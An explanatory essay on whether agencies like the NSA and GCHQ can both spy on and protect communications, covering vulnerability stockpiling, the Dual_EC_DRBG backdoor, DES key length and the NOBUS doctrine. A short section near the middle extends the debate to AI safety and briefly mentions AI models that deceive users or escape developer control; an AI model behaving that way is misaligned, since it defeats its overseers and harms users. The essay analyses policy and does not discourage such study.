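# Offense against defense in security agencies, from cryptography to AI

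## Agencies that both attack and protect communications

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) are intelligence agencies that collect signals intelligence, which means spying by intercepting or breaking into communications and computers. They also protect their own countries' communications and computers from the same kind of spying. An agency that does both is called a dual-mission agency.

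Critics have long argued that the spying undermines the protection, because a weakness that lets the NSA read a foreign government's mail may also let a criminal read a hospital's. Defenders answer that the people who break systems often know best how to secure them. Most of the evidence comes from computer security and cryptography, the craft of encoding messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. The argument has recently extended to artificial intelligence, because some AI models can now find and use weaknesses in software, and governments have asked the same agencies to judge how dangerous those models are.

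The NSA belongs to both the US Department of War and the country's intelligence community. It collects intelligence for policymakers and military forces from foreign communications, radar and weapons systems, according to its recruitment page *Mission Is Just The Beginning*. Its Cybersecurity Directorate, created in 2019, protects weapons manufacturers, critical infrastructure and the government's most sensitive systems. Dave Luber, then the directorate's deputy director, told Federal News Network that it combines threat intelligence, cryptographic knowledge, defensive operations and vulnerability analysis. The NSA deliberately combines intelligence gathering with defense. *NSA to Launch Cybersecurity Directorate* (Security Magazine, 2019) described the directorate as unifying foreign intelligence and cyber defense, and the recruitment page lists "combined defense and offense operations"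 among the agency's services to government customers.

Since 2016, GCHQ's protective arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has advised businesses, public bodies and private individuals on security and helped them recover from successful attacks.

### Flaws, exploits and keys

A foreign ministry that the NSA would like to spy on and a hospital in Ohio might both use the same popular model of router, the box that passes traffic between a local network and the wider internet.

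A vulnerability, or flaw, can be a programming mistake in a hospital's router that lets anyone who sends an oddly formed request get in without a password. The *Communication Security Establishment Equities Management Framework Fact Sheet*, from Canada's signals intelligence agency, applies the term to any weakness in how people design, build, run or manage a system that gives an unauthorized user access. A program that sends the odd request and takes over the router is an exploit. The flaw is called a zero-day while the router's maker doesn't know about it, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Once the maker finds out, it can write a patch, a software update that removes the mistake, and the hospital is safe from that particular attack once it installs the patch.

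A backdoor has the same effect as a flaw, but somebody put it there deliberately. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, compare it to a key under a doormat, which lets in anyone who knows where to look.

The router also encrypts traffic. Cryptographers normally publish the method of encryption so that other experts can look for mistakes in it. Secrecy then depends on the key, a string of ones and zeros that outsiders must not learn. With a strong cipher, an attacker has no better option than to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. The router must make the key from random bits so that nobody can guess it. Someone who can predict those bits can work out the key and read the traffic without finding a flaw in the cipher.

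The agencies call the conflict "equities", meaning a government's competing interests in using a flaw to spy and in having it fixed. British usage differs slightly. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees GCHQ's decisions about flaws, explains in *The Equities Process* that an "equity" is a vulnerability known to GCHQ.

### How the two jobs came to collide

For much of the twentieth century, agencies rarely had to choose between attacking and protecting communications. Rival states built their own cipher machines and ran their own networks, so an American who found a flaw in a Soviet machine could keep it secret for years without putting anyone at home at risk. In an interview with Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013, the security writer Bruce Schneier said the NSA could defend American radios and attack Soviet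 ones "because the radios were different" (Techdirt, *Snowden And Schneier Point Out Another Reason Not To Undermine Internet Security*). Now both sides use Windows computers, Cisco routers and the same internet protocols.

The President's Review Group, a panel that Barack Obama appointed after Snowden's leaks, extended this argument in 2013. When only soldiers used a system, their commanders could order a repair in secret, and the enemy's equipment stayed as weak as before. The Pentagon can't give such orders to civilian users such as hospitals. To protect a hospital's router, its maker has to send the patch to every customer, including foreign ministries. Adversaries can learn what the defenders know by studying the patch, even if they never install it. For this reason the panel concluded that signals intelligence and protection "conflict more fundamentally than before".

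The same change gives an agency a reason to fix flaws. The panel noted that the military now buys much of its hardware and software from commercial suppliers, so a flaw in a router may expose an air base as well as a hospital.

Agencies have resolved this conflict differently at different times. In *Dual-Use Technologies and the Equities Issue* (2008), Schneier wrote that the NSA tended to keep flaws secret in the 1980s, became more open in the 1990s, returned to secrecy after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and had begun to open up again by the time he wrote. His examples of the latest change were the NSA's help in securing Windows Vista and GCHQ's reports of bugs to the makers of PGPDisk, a disk-encryption program. Schneier was an informed outsider and offered no internal records to support this account. But Landau's *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure*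 (2014) also describes a change in the mid-1990s, when the NSA went from delaying the spread of cryptography to helping private companies secure their networks, even though the targets of American spying could use the same protections.

Shared encryption is older than the internet boom, so the contrast with the Cold War is slightly overstated. Kostyuk and Landau point out that manufacturers built the US government's 1977 Data Encryption Standard (DES) into equipment that industry and sometimes foreign governments used. The body that published DES is still at the center of the dispute.

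### NIST and its duty to consult the NSA

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency within the US Department of Commerce, publishes the encryption standards that federal bodies must follow for everything outside national security. Many others follow them voluntarily. DES became an American banking standard in 1981 (NIST 2016). Its replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), is the preferred cipher for Wi-Fi, and one widely used version of the protocol that secures web traffic requires every product to support it. A mistake in a NIST standard would therefore very likely end up in routers at both government ministries and hospitals.

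NIST has relied on the NSA from the beginning. Kostyuk and Landau write that NIST employed no cryptographers when it asked for proposals for DES in 1973, so the NSA had to evaluate them. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave NIST clear responsibility for civilian federal standards but also directed it to draw on the NSA's technical advice. Two years later the agencies signed an agreement on how this would work, which set up a working group with three members from each agency and allowed either agency to take disputes to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense. Kostyuk and Landau think Defense was extremely likely to win any such dispute. In several disputes, including one over digital signatures (a way to prove who sent a message), the NSA's view prevailed over that of NIST's members. Most outsiders did not know this. To cryptographers, NIST seemed to ignore their objections, although its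 staff had argued for the method that industry preferred.

NIST says that the law still requires it to consult several agencies, including the NSA, to avoid duplicated work and to keep civilian standards compatible with those for national security systems. Technical staff from NIST and the NSA meet every month. NSA employees may co-write standards, comment on drafts or submit ciphers. NIST promises to credit any contribution that significantly affects a standard, though the law forbids it to name some of the NSA staff involved. It acknowledges a possible "tension" between its own mission of spreading strong cryptography and the missions of law enforcement and national security agencies, but insists that it makes the final decisions itself. In its *Cryptographic Standards Statement* (2013), issued days after the first press reports of NSA tampering, NIST promised that it "would not deliberately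 weaken a cryptographic standard".

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objects to how NIST describes its legal position. He agrees that the law requires NIST to consult the NSA, but says that it never requires the consultation to be secret (Bernstein 2020). If the NSA's comments were published, outside experts could examine and dispute them, which they cannot do with something an NSA mathematician said at a monthly meeting.

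The NSA also has a reason not to weaken NIST's ciphers. It has approved some of them, including AES, to protect American secrets up to the Top Secret level. If it had secretly weakened one of those, it would have risked exposing its own government's files.

### Planted weaknesses, silence and slanted advice

People who say that spying makes the public less safe can mean different things, and the router example helps distinguish them.

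An agency can plant a weakness, creating a danger that did not exist before. Suppose the NSA persuades a router maker, or a standards body that the maker follows, to adopt a random number generator whose output the NSA can predict. The agency can then work out the keys made by every router of that model, and so read a ministry's cables or a hospital's patient records. Anyone who stole or rediscovered the secret could do the same. Files leaked by Snowden, which Kostyuk and Landau quote, show that the NSA has pursued this course. In them, the agency wrote of inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems. Kostyuk and Landau conclude that Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized in 2006, was an example.

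An agency can also keep quiet about a flaw it did not create. Suppose the NSA merely found the programmer's mistake. If it tells the maker, the ministry and the hospital both get the patch and the NSA loses its way in. If it says nothing, both stay exposed, and the harm to the hospital depends on whether anyone else finds the flaw and how soon. Nobody disputes that agencies withhold flaws. GCHQ (2018) stated openly that it does not disclose every vulnerability it finds, and according to IPCO its decisions depend on whether keeping one secret brings a "clear and overriding national security benefit". The United States has its own procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The President's Review Group worried that the staff who inform such decisions may be reluctant to see a patch close a route they have found into a system. Partly for that reason, it wanted to move the NSA's defenders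 into a separate agency.

An agency can also weaken security through its advice. Suppose the router's maker asks the NSA how long its keys should be, and the NSA recommends a length that will defeat any ordinary criminal but not the NSA's own computers. The router meets its specification and contains no backdoor, and the agency is not concealing any mistake it has found. But the hospital has less protection than it could have had, and the margin shrinks every year as computers get faster.

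Citing an internal NSA history, Kostyuk and Landau report that pressure from the agency forced IBM to accept a 56-bit key for the DES cipher instead of the 64-bit key it had wanted. The shorter key reduced the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, and its partners used a purpose-built machine costing $250,000 to break a DES message in 56 hours. At the same rate, a comparable search through 64-bit keys would have taken about 20 months. The pressure is documented, but it is an inference, though a natural one, that the NSA applied it in order to read other people's traffic.

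Slanted advice is probably the hardest of these to prove, because an adviser acting in bad faith and one who honestly disagrees can recommend the same thing. Advice may also be slanted without bad faith, since someone who has spent a career breaking ciphers may sincerely believe that a 56-bit key is enough for a bank. The 1989 agreement made the NSA's deputy director for information security, nominally a defender, the agency's point of contact for the working group with NIST, but Kostyuk and Landau note that the NSA had filled that post with someone from signals intelligence.

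### The same choice in AI safety

Suppose a government tester finds that a new AI model can discover the router's flaw unaided and write a working exploit for it. The tester could tell the router's maker and press the model's developer to delay release until hospitals have installed the patch. A colleague in signals intelligence might prefer to use the model in secret for a few months first. In the United States, the NSA already has a part in such judgments. Executive Order 14409 applies the term "covered frontier models" to AI models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, which the government sets with the NSA. Outsiders can't inspect that threshold, just as they couldn't follow the arguments inside the working group with NIST.

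The incentives may be different for AI safety, however. A spy gains directly from a weak router in a foreign ministry, but it is much less obvious what a spy would gain from an AI model that deceives its users or escapes its developer's control. An agency that runs AI models on its own networks would also have good reason to want them safe. But it could still want to keep a model's capabilities secret, or to set the safety threshold to suit its own operations. It is unclear whether AI safety work inside a security agency would face all the pressures that cryptography faced or only some of them.

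## The view that offense wins when one agency does both

The case against dual-mission agencies doesn't require anyone inside them to act in bad faith. It rests on incentives, and it could hold even if every NSA employee cared deeply about the hospital in Ohio. Its best-known proponents are Schneier, Bernstein and Landau, along with the computer scientist Steven Bellovin and the cryptographer Matthew Green. They differ on important points, but together their writings support an argument with four premises:

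1. Successful spying produces results that an agency can show to ministers, while an attack that never happened leaves nothing to show.
2. When a weakness does harm, the public pays most of the cost and the agency pays little.
3. Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing that the balance is wrong and correcting it.
4. A protective role gives the agency trust and access that its spies can use.

If all this is true, offense will tend to win inside a joint agency even when everyone there means well. Schneier (2014) concluded this about the NSA in *It's Time to Break Up the NSA*. He thought the agency had begun to put intelligence gathering ahead of security.

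### Credit for a successful attack

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge engineer who helped found the economics of information security, described the incentive to favor offense in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He asks the reader to imagine running an American agency with an economic intelligence mission, where a computer scientist has just found a way into Windows 2000. Telling Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The head of the agency would get credit for each successful operation abroad, but senior officials would probably never learn of foreign successes against American targets. Anderson adds that the temptation to keep quiet is greater in small countries, which have fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to spy on.

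Defenders also struggle to show results because software has so many flaws. Suppose, as Anderson does, that Windows contains a million bugs and that each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A government defender who tests for ten million hours a year will find about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about 1 percent. The defender therefore probably can't point to a single attack that a year's work prevented. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but his assumptions give the lower figures, which help his argument.)

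Evidence about careers inside the NSA is thinner. Errata Security's *The NSA 0day debate* (2017), a reply to Schneier, disagrees with him but supports Anderson on this point. It says that promotion at the NSA depends on efficiency and that people who collect flaws without using them soon lose their place. Washington Monthly's *The Difference Between Offense and Defense in Cybersecurity* (2013) cites officials who called moving from defense to offense a common career pattern. Both reports fit the theory, but people may also change jobs because they find attacking more interesting, and neither report connects anyone's promotion to a decision about a particular flaw.

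Defensive failures have become much more visible since Anderson wrote. *Under the Radar* (Landau 2014) describes a period when foreign hackers were stealing from American companies and government sites and nobody acknowledged it publicly. That ended in 2005, when *Time* reported that hackers, apparently from China, had taken files from four US military sites. Reports of thefts from Google, Lockheed Martin and many other companies followed, and by 2011 the deputy secretary of defense was calling such theft the most significant long-term cyber threat to the country. Google asked the NSA for help after finding intruders in Gmail accounts. An agency can take credit for giving that kind of help, and its director may have to answer for a disastrous breach.

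This weakens the premise without refuting it. A breach shows that somebody failed, but people usually blame the victim or the software's maker. The official who decided years earlier to leave the flaw open is unlikely to hear about it.

### Who pays for a weak system

Anderson wrote in *The Threat* that, as a general rule, security fails when "Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure". His standard example was the cash machine. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. On this view, a signals intelligence agency is in the position of the British bank, because if criminals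 get into a hospital through a flaw that the agency kept secret, the hospital bears the loss.

Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, in *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (2010), modeled the choice between disclosing and stockpiling software flaws as a game between two rival states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can tell the maker, which protects both countries, or stockpile it, without knowing whether its rival has already found it. A state's payoff is 1 if it alone holds the flaw, −1 if only its rival holds it, and 0 if the flaw is disclosed. As long as the flaw stays open, each state also loses an amount δ, between 0 and 1, to crime and general insecurity.

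Take two equally skilled states, and suppose the rival always stockpiles. A quarter of the time only the first state finds the flaw, and stockpiling gains it 1 − δ. Half the time both find it, so the advantages cancel and stockpiling simply costs δ. In the remaining quarter only the rival finds it, and the first state's policy makes no difference. Stockpiling therefore pays when

¼(1 − δ) > ½δ, which means δ < ⅓.

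If leaders count the cost of crime as zero, both states always stockpile, regardless of their skill. If they count it as more than one third, at least one state discloses. The two never settle into disclosing everything unless δ equals 1, because a state that expects its rival to disclose has an incentive to keep what it finds secret.

Moore and colleagues suspect that the true δ is higher than military commanders assume. An agency that ignores the hospital's losses acts as though δ were close to zero, so it stockpiles when disclosure would be better for the country as a whole. But the players in this model are whole states. An agency that only spied would be just as tempted to stockpile, perhaps more so, so the model supports the premise about losses but is little help in deciding whether one agency should do both jobs.

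The NSA does bear some of the harm, however, because the military relies on commercial products. Landau traces this dependence to 1994, when Secretary of Defense William Perry directed contractors to use off-the-shelf products unless only a custom military design would do. A 1996 law pushed federal agencies the same way. In the Gulf and Kosovo wars of the 1990s, American forces also needed secure equipment that they could give to temporary partners, whom Washington did not fully trust, without revealing how the government's own systems worked. Commercial products met that need only if their security was good. These pressures raised δ in the game, and Landau thinks they help explain why the NSA began helping companies secure their products.

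This is a serious objection, but it applies more to mistakes that the NSA merely finds than to a backdoor that only the NSA can open. Bernstein, on his blog cr.yp.to (2026), quotes an NSA budget document, leaked in 2013, that describes making commercial products exploitable while, "to the consumer and other adversaries", their security "remains intact". Anyone who believed that would expect the weakness to do almost no harm to defense.

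Errata Security also disputes the premise, using the example of ETERNALBLUE, an NSA exploit for Windows that an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. It argues that nobody would have researched or found the underlying flaw if the NSA had never acquired it, so the agency's silence left Microsoft's customers no worse off. That may be right while the flaw stays secret. But if nobody else would have found it, the NSA was wholly responsible for the danger once the exploit leaked.

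### Decisions that outsiders can't check

For years the director of the NSA could decide alone whether to keep a flaw or disclose it, according to Jason Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016). Work on a wider government procedure began in 2008, but outsiders still knew very little about it. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014), Schneier complained that a recent White House explanation had left him with more questions. He wanted to know who made the decisions, how often anyone reviewed them and how many flaws the government was holding. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli weapon that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, had used four zero-days, and Schneier guessed that a government willing to use four on one operation probably had 100 or more.

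Two years later the Shadow Brokers released a first batch of NSA tools. Officials had said that the government disclosed flaws except in narrow circumstances, and Schneier (2016) concluded in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the leak proved them wrong. The leak did prove that the NSA had kept some flaws, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the exceptions were narrow or wide without knowing how many flaws the agency had found and disclosed over the same period. They also learned what they did through a theft, which is not a dependable form of oversight.

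NIST, the only civilian body with a formal place in these discussions, had too few people to resist the NSA. When Congress gave it responsibility for civilian standards in 1987, its computer security operation had 16 employees and a budget of $1.1 million. The NSA's unclassified computer security program alone had 300 employees and $40 million, according to Landau's *On NSA's Subversion of NIST's Algorithm* (2014).

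Secrecy has limits, because cryptographers can test a published standard without seeing records of the meetings behind it. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed publicly how Dual_EC_DRBG could conceal a backdoor, but NIST went on recommending it until the Snowden leaks six years later.

Secrecy can also make an agency look worse than it is. Many people suspected that the NSA had weakened the design of the DES cipher. Landau notes that researchers in the early 1990s found that DES had been built to resist attacks that IBM and the NSA, but not the public, knew about in 1975. An agency's secrecy therefore doesn't show whether it favors offense or defense. Secrecy makes either bias harder to correct, but the claim that the bias is toward offense has to rest on the arguments about credit and cost.

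### What companies show a protector

A company that would not show its products to a foreign spy may willingly show them to a government office that promises to check their security. From 1984, the NSA's Commercial Comsec Endorsement Program vetted commercial devices for protecting communications. Landau observes that this gave the agency a head start in examining what industry was building. That head start could help with either offense or defense.

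The NSA's Commercial Solutions Center supposedly assessed companies' security products for government buyers. Privacy SOS reproduces a report, based on a leaked NSA document, that the agency also used the center's "sensitive, co-operative relationships with specific industry partners" to insert vulnerabilities. This is the most direct evidence for the premise, because the NSA itself describes spies using a protective office.

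Official standards give the NSA another kind of access. Green points out in his Cryptography Engineering blog post *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that a company would be deeply suspicious if the NSA asked it to adopt a strange algorithm of its own. Once NIST has approved the algorithm, the request looks ordinary, and the company will find it hard to refuse its biggest customer.

Extended Random, named in Green's title, was a 2008 proposal to add more random data to the protocol that secures web traffic. The addition was harmless in itself, but it made the suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG much easier to use. The proposal's main author appears to have been Margaret Salter, who worked in the Information Assurance Directorate, then the NSA's defensive arm. Her name is on the draft, but the motive for the proposal is an inference, and Green concedes that with backdoors "you never really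 get absolute proof".

An agency that abuses trust may lose it, which should make a farsighted director cautious. Landau writes that the directorate "compromised itself" with Extended Random and risked the reputation it had earned through years of useful work. But the spies get their access at once, while exposure may come a decade later or never. If it does come, the people who made the decision may have retired.

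### Routine sabotage or a lean in doubtful cases

People who accept some version of this argument can disagree about how serious the problem is. In the strong version, deliberate sabotage is normal and the protective mission serves largely to disguise it. In the weak version, the agency does real protective work but favors offense in doubtful cases.

Bernstein makes the strong claim that the NSA has "again and again sabotaged cryptographic standards". He calls its security role a "cover story" and describes its defensive department as the main channel for sabotage. The same suspicion drives his campaign over post-quantum encryption. His best evidence is the leaked budget, which gave about $250 million a year to the project for making commercial products exploitable. Schneier cites similar language from BULLRUN, the NSA's program against encryption. These documents show that the NSA planned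 and paid for sabotage, but not that its defenders were only pretending to defend.

Landau used the same leaks and came to a different view. She thinks it unlikely that the defensive directorate's public work was "merely an elaborate decoy." As far as the documents show, the NSA used its most powerful hacking tools against selected targets, so the directorate's protections did protect most people. She describes the directorate's intentions as apparently pure. But she concludes that the NSA is the wrong institution to give telecommunications companies security advice, partly because the business is international and foreign customers won't trust it.

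Most people in this camp accept that governments will hack. Schneier called targeted hacking of foreign networks "the best of the NSA" and reserved his harshest criticism for the deliberate weakening of products that everyone uses. In *Going Bright*, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2013) argued that police who need a wiretap should exploit existing bugs, because building new access into networks would endanger everyone. In *Security Risks of Government Hacking*, Schneier says investigators should report every flaw they find and use it only until the maker issues a patch. In a 2014 post to a mailing list run by the security firm Immunity, a critic wrote that such proposals assume the supply of flaws is endless, so an agency can give up each one and look for the next.

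A long series of standards that the NSA supported and hostile experts then failed to break would be good evidence against the strong claim, especially if the agency relied on those standards for its own secrets. Bernstein could answer that the NSA probably knows attacks that the public doesn't, as he presumes about post-quantum ciphers. He could use that answer to dismiss almost any evidence that a standard is secure, which is a reason to be wary of it. The answer is also less convincing for ciphers that protect American secrets, such as AES.

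The weak claim is hard to test. Schneier accepted in 2014 that the NSA disclosed most of the flaws it found, but the agency could still have been biased toward offense, because most of those flaws may have been of little use to spies. The informative cases are those where a flaw was both valuable for spying and dangerous at home. If records showed that defenders regularly got such flaws disclosed over the objections of signals intelligence staff, that would be strong evidence against the weak claim.

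One episode from the 1990s counts somewhat against this view. In September 1997 Brian Snow, the technical director of the NSA's defensive directorate, became co-chair of the agency's working group with NIST, taking a seat that signals intelligence staff had held. The group then supported the open competition that produced AES. The NSA was still a joint agency, so its structure alone did not decide the outcome. But incentives had also shifted, because the Pentagon had come to depend on commercial products and Congress was considering bills to loosen export controls on encryption. And within a few years the NSA was promoting Dual_EC_DRBG while it supported AES.

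## The view that one agency can serve both ends

Officials who defend joint agencies rarely deny that offense and defense conflict. Michael Daniel, Barack Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, addressed the conflict in April 2014, shortly after news broke of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. He agreed in *Heartbleed* (Daniel, 2014) that a huge stockpile of secret flaws would leave Americans unprotected, and that the government should usually disclose the flaws it finds. But he thought giving up secret flaws entirely would be a mistake.

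People on this side claim that one agency should both attack and defend, and that governments should keep some flaws secret. Someone can accept either claim without the other. Schneier, for example, wanted to break up the NSA, yet in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014) he wrote that the United States should fix almost all the flaws it finds, "But not all, yet."

### What attackers can teach defenders

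Ian Levy, then technical director of the NCSC, GCHQ's protective arm, told the New Statesman (2019) that security work needs people who look for ways around rules. When a company asked the NCSC about a product, his staff treated the software as a set of rules and asked whether the rules were complete and consistent, and whether there was a way through them. Criminals will ask the same questions, so someone who has spent years breaking into foreign routers should be good at checking a hospital's routers.

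Intelligence agencies also have information that other defenders lack. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that Britain tried several arrangements before deciding to put its cyber advisers "where the skills and the data were". GCHQ had both the experts and secret data collected under warrant. Private companies hold most of the data about attacks, and Hannigan thought the main benefit came from letting the same people study the secret and private-sector data together.

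In *Lawful Hacking*, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2014) accept this argument in principle, since spies who get into a foreign system may learn that their own country's systems have the same weakness. But they say that the NSA worked very differently in practice. Its defenders could warn a manufacturer if people used the product mainly in the United States and in small countries unlikely to harm the United States. In most other cases, the defenders had to wait while the spies went on collecting intelligence. Bellovin and colleagues call this a fairly open secret, but the only source they cite is Landau's interview with an unnamed person.

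Levy gave another argument for the joint agency, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. He argued that if the NCSC left GCHQ, the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them, so Britain would probably be less safe. At present the head of the NCSC normally makes the final decision, whereas the NSA runs the secretariat of the American process. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* objects that the NCSC's head was also a director of GCHQ, and cites a British committee that had heard of "unresolved tensions" from this arrangement.

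Levy's argument shows that defenders need to know about the flaws spies find and have a say in how to handle them. It doesn't show that defenders and spies need the same boss, because a law could give a separate agency that knowledge and that say. But a law can only make spies share the flaws they admit to knowing about, and a defender in the same agency may hear about a flaw much earlier.

### Disarming one side

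Rob Joyce, who held Daniel's post under Donald Trump, argued in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing* (2017) that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile states would keep finding and using them. He added that he knew of no country that disclosed everything.

Daniel said that if the United States disclosed the flaws it keeps secret, it would lose intelligence that can stop a terrorist attack or the theft of a company's designs, and a way to find more dangerous flaws that foreign hackers are already using. British officials also cite the pursuit of people who sexually exploit children, according to IPCO. Hannigan remarked that an agency can't simply ask a terrorist network for its login details.

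Dave Aitel, a former NSA security scientist, and Matt Tait, who had worked at GCHQ, compare hacking with older methods of spying in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016). They point out that intercepting messages inside a foreign country once meant risking an agent's life for a few scraps of conversation, while hacking gets more information and puts nobody in danger. They also warn that an agency without hacking tools may turn to mass collection, which intrudes on many more innocent people.

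They therefore regard the American Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) as harmful to intelligence work, since Russia and China have nothing like it. A reply, Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs*, objects that the process exists to weigh other interests against those of the intelligence agencies, so it will sometimes hinder the NSA if it is working properly.

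The comparison with disarmament is also misleading in one respect, because a country that scraps a missile leaves its enemy's missiles intact. When the NSA gets a router flaw fixed, it loses access, but so does any rival that had found the same flaw. Schneier added that Western countries have more infrastructure, wealth and intellectual property to protect than China, Russia or North Korea, so they gain more from repairs.

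### How much protection a patch buys

The benefit of fixing a flaw depends heavily on whether rivals have it too. Joyce thought this unlikely. Aitel and Tait wrote that there was no clear evidence of overlap between American zero-days and those of Russia or China. They argued that reporting flaws one at a time therefore does little to stop foreign hackers, though giving a software maker several hundred at once might. Aitel wrote on his policy blog, CyberSecPolitics (2020), that if China has almost unlimited ways to attack Microsoft Word, for example, losing one hardly matters.

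Schneier accepted that flaws seem to be plentiful, but said that some are much easier to find than others. If a router's software contains 10,000 equally hard-to-find flaws, and the NSA holds 50 of them and a rival 100, they will share half a flaw on average (50 × 100 ÷ 10,000). If both instead draw their flaws from the easiest 500, they will share about ten (50 × 100 ÷ 500), a fifth of the NSA's collection. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years before two people independently found it within two days of each other, which suggests that searches can converge in this way.

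Joyce doubted the overlap because the government can't see what its adversaries have found. But this means he couldn't know whether there was overlap, so it isn't evidence that overlap is unlikely. The missing evidence that Aitel and Tait mention doesn't make overlap unlikely either, since every government involved keeps its collection secret.

Officials also say they keep few of the flaws they find, and both Hannigan and the former NSA deputy director Richard Ledgett put disclosures above 90 percent. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because one flaw in Windows can expose more hospitals than a hundred flaws in obscure programs. Many of the disclosed flaws may also have been useless to spies, as Schneier complained. Aitel and Tait, who are on the other side of the debate, agree that disclosure is the better choice when the government has no use for a flaw.

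They make a better point when they say that most breaches in the United States involve no zero-days. An agency that wanted to help hospitals might do more good by working on phishing, in which attackers trick people into letting them in. Spies still want zero-days because some targets are much better defended than a hospital.

### Weaknesses that nobody else can use

Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* quotes a test that Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, proposed for deciding which weaknesses to keep. Hayden would ask who else could exploit the weakness. If exploiting it took "four acres of Cray" supercomputers, he saw no legal or ethical duty to fix it and thought the NSA could use it to keep Americans safe. The agency calls this idea NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

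Buchanan gives an example that fits Hayden's description. Diffie-Hellman lets two computers agree on a key over an open line, and many systems that use it rely on the same few large prime numbers. By one estimate, a machine costing several hundred million dollars could crack one of these primes a year. Cracking a single prime would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted connections that companies use to link their offices. No criminal gang could afford the machine, although a rich rival state might. Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger, two researchers who studied the method, infer that such cracking explains the NSA's known abilities better than any alternative, but Buchanan says nobody outside the agency knows for certain.

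By contrast, anyone who has the exploit for the flaw in the hospital's router can run it on an ordinary laptop, so the NSA's only advantage is knowing something that others don't. It loses that advantage if a rival finds the same flaw or an insider leaks it. Hannigan conceded that leaks and thefts had changed the calculation, though he still thought agencies needed some flaws.

Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, proposes that an agency limit the danger by using a flaw only while no one else knows about it, and telling the maker as soon as it suspects that someone else does. He says the NSA followed this rule with ETERNALBLUE, its exploit for Windows. When the Shadow Brokers advertised stolen tools by name, the agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch before the group released them.

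The rule depends on noticing the loss in time. The Shadow Brokers announced what they had, but a foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet. Daniel wanted agencies to answer nine questions before keeping a flaw secret, including how likely the government would be to know if somebody else was exploiting it. Buchanan thinks the NOBUS approach worked for a while but its era is ending, partly because America's adversaries have become more skilled.

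### Hacking instead of backdoors

Some of the agencies' critics argue for government hacking for their own reasons. The FBI wanted a law requiring internet services to build in wiretapping access for police. Bellovin and colleagues had already argued that police should exploit existing flaws instead, and in *Lawful Hacking* they worked out how. They warned that built-in access can be abused, citing Greece, where someone used a phone network's wiretapping system to listen to the prime minister's calls.

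Like Schneier, Bellovin and colleagues wanted police to report each flaw to the software's maker, but they wanted it reported immediately. Police could use the flaw only until the patch reached the suspect. Bellovin and colleagues thought this would usually leave enough time. Makers commonly issue patches every month or six weeks, and many people install them late. One study found up-to-date versions of Java, a common piece of software, in only about 5 percent of web browsers. Police also need the flaw only once, because they can get back in without it after installing their wiretap. As long as police found new flaws faster than makers fixed old ones, more police hacking would lead to more repairs.

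(Bellovin and colleagues also cite an average life of 312 days for zero-day exploits, but a flaw that police had reported would probably not last as long.)

In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, GCHQ experts Levy and Robinson (2018) objected to relying on hacking alone, because police would need flaws "on the shelf" while campaigners demanded that governments disclose them all. They also expected this reliance to feed a shady market in exploits. Reporting flaws immediately partly answers the first objection, since a reported flaw stays usable for a while, but it does not address the market. Levy and Robinson suggested that messaging companies could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat.

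The same compromise is much harder to apply to spies. Aitel and Tait say that an agency needs about two years to make full use of a flaw, far longer than most patches take. Disclosure can also expose past operations. A careful foreign ministry may record all the traffic on its network. Once Microsoft patches a flaw, the ministry's experts can work out what an attack through it would look like, search the recordings for one and find the computers the NSA broke into. Bellovin and colleagues wrote only about police and thought the NSA's situation was different, so their argument gives limited support to an intelligence agency that wants to keep flaws for years.

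Permission to hack hasn't stopped agencies from seeking backdoors, though it may be a good substitute for them. Levy and Robinson sought access to encrypted messages although British law already allowed hacking, and the NSA paid to weaken commercial products while it was breaking into foreign networks.

### Where the two views part

Both sides agree that spying has value and that governments should fix most flaws. They disagree about six questions that evidence could help to settle:

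1. **Have agencies weakened public standards?** The argument that a few secret flaws do little harm applies to mistakes that already exist. It is no defense of a weakness that an agency plants in every product that follows a standard.
2. **Does a secret weakness stay exclusive?** Hayden's test fails if rivals often find the same flaws or if agencies can't keep their exploits safe from thieves.
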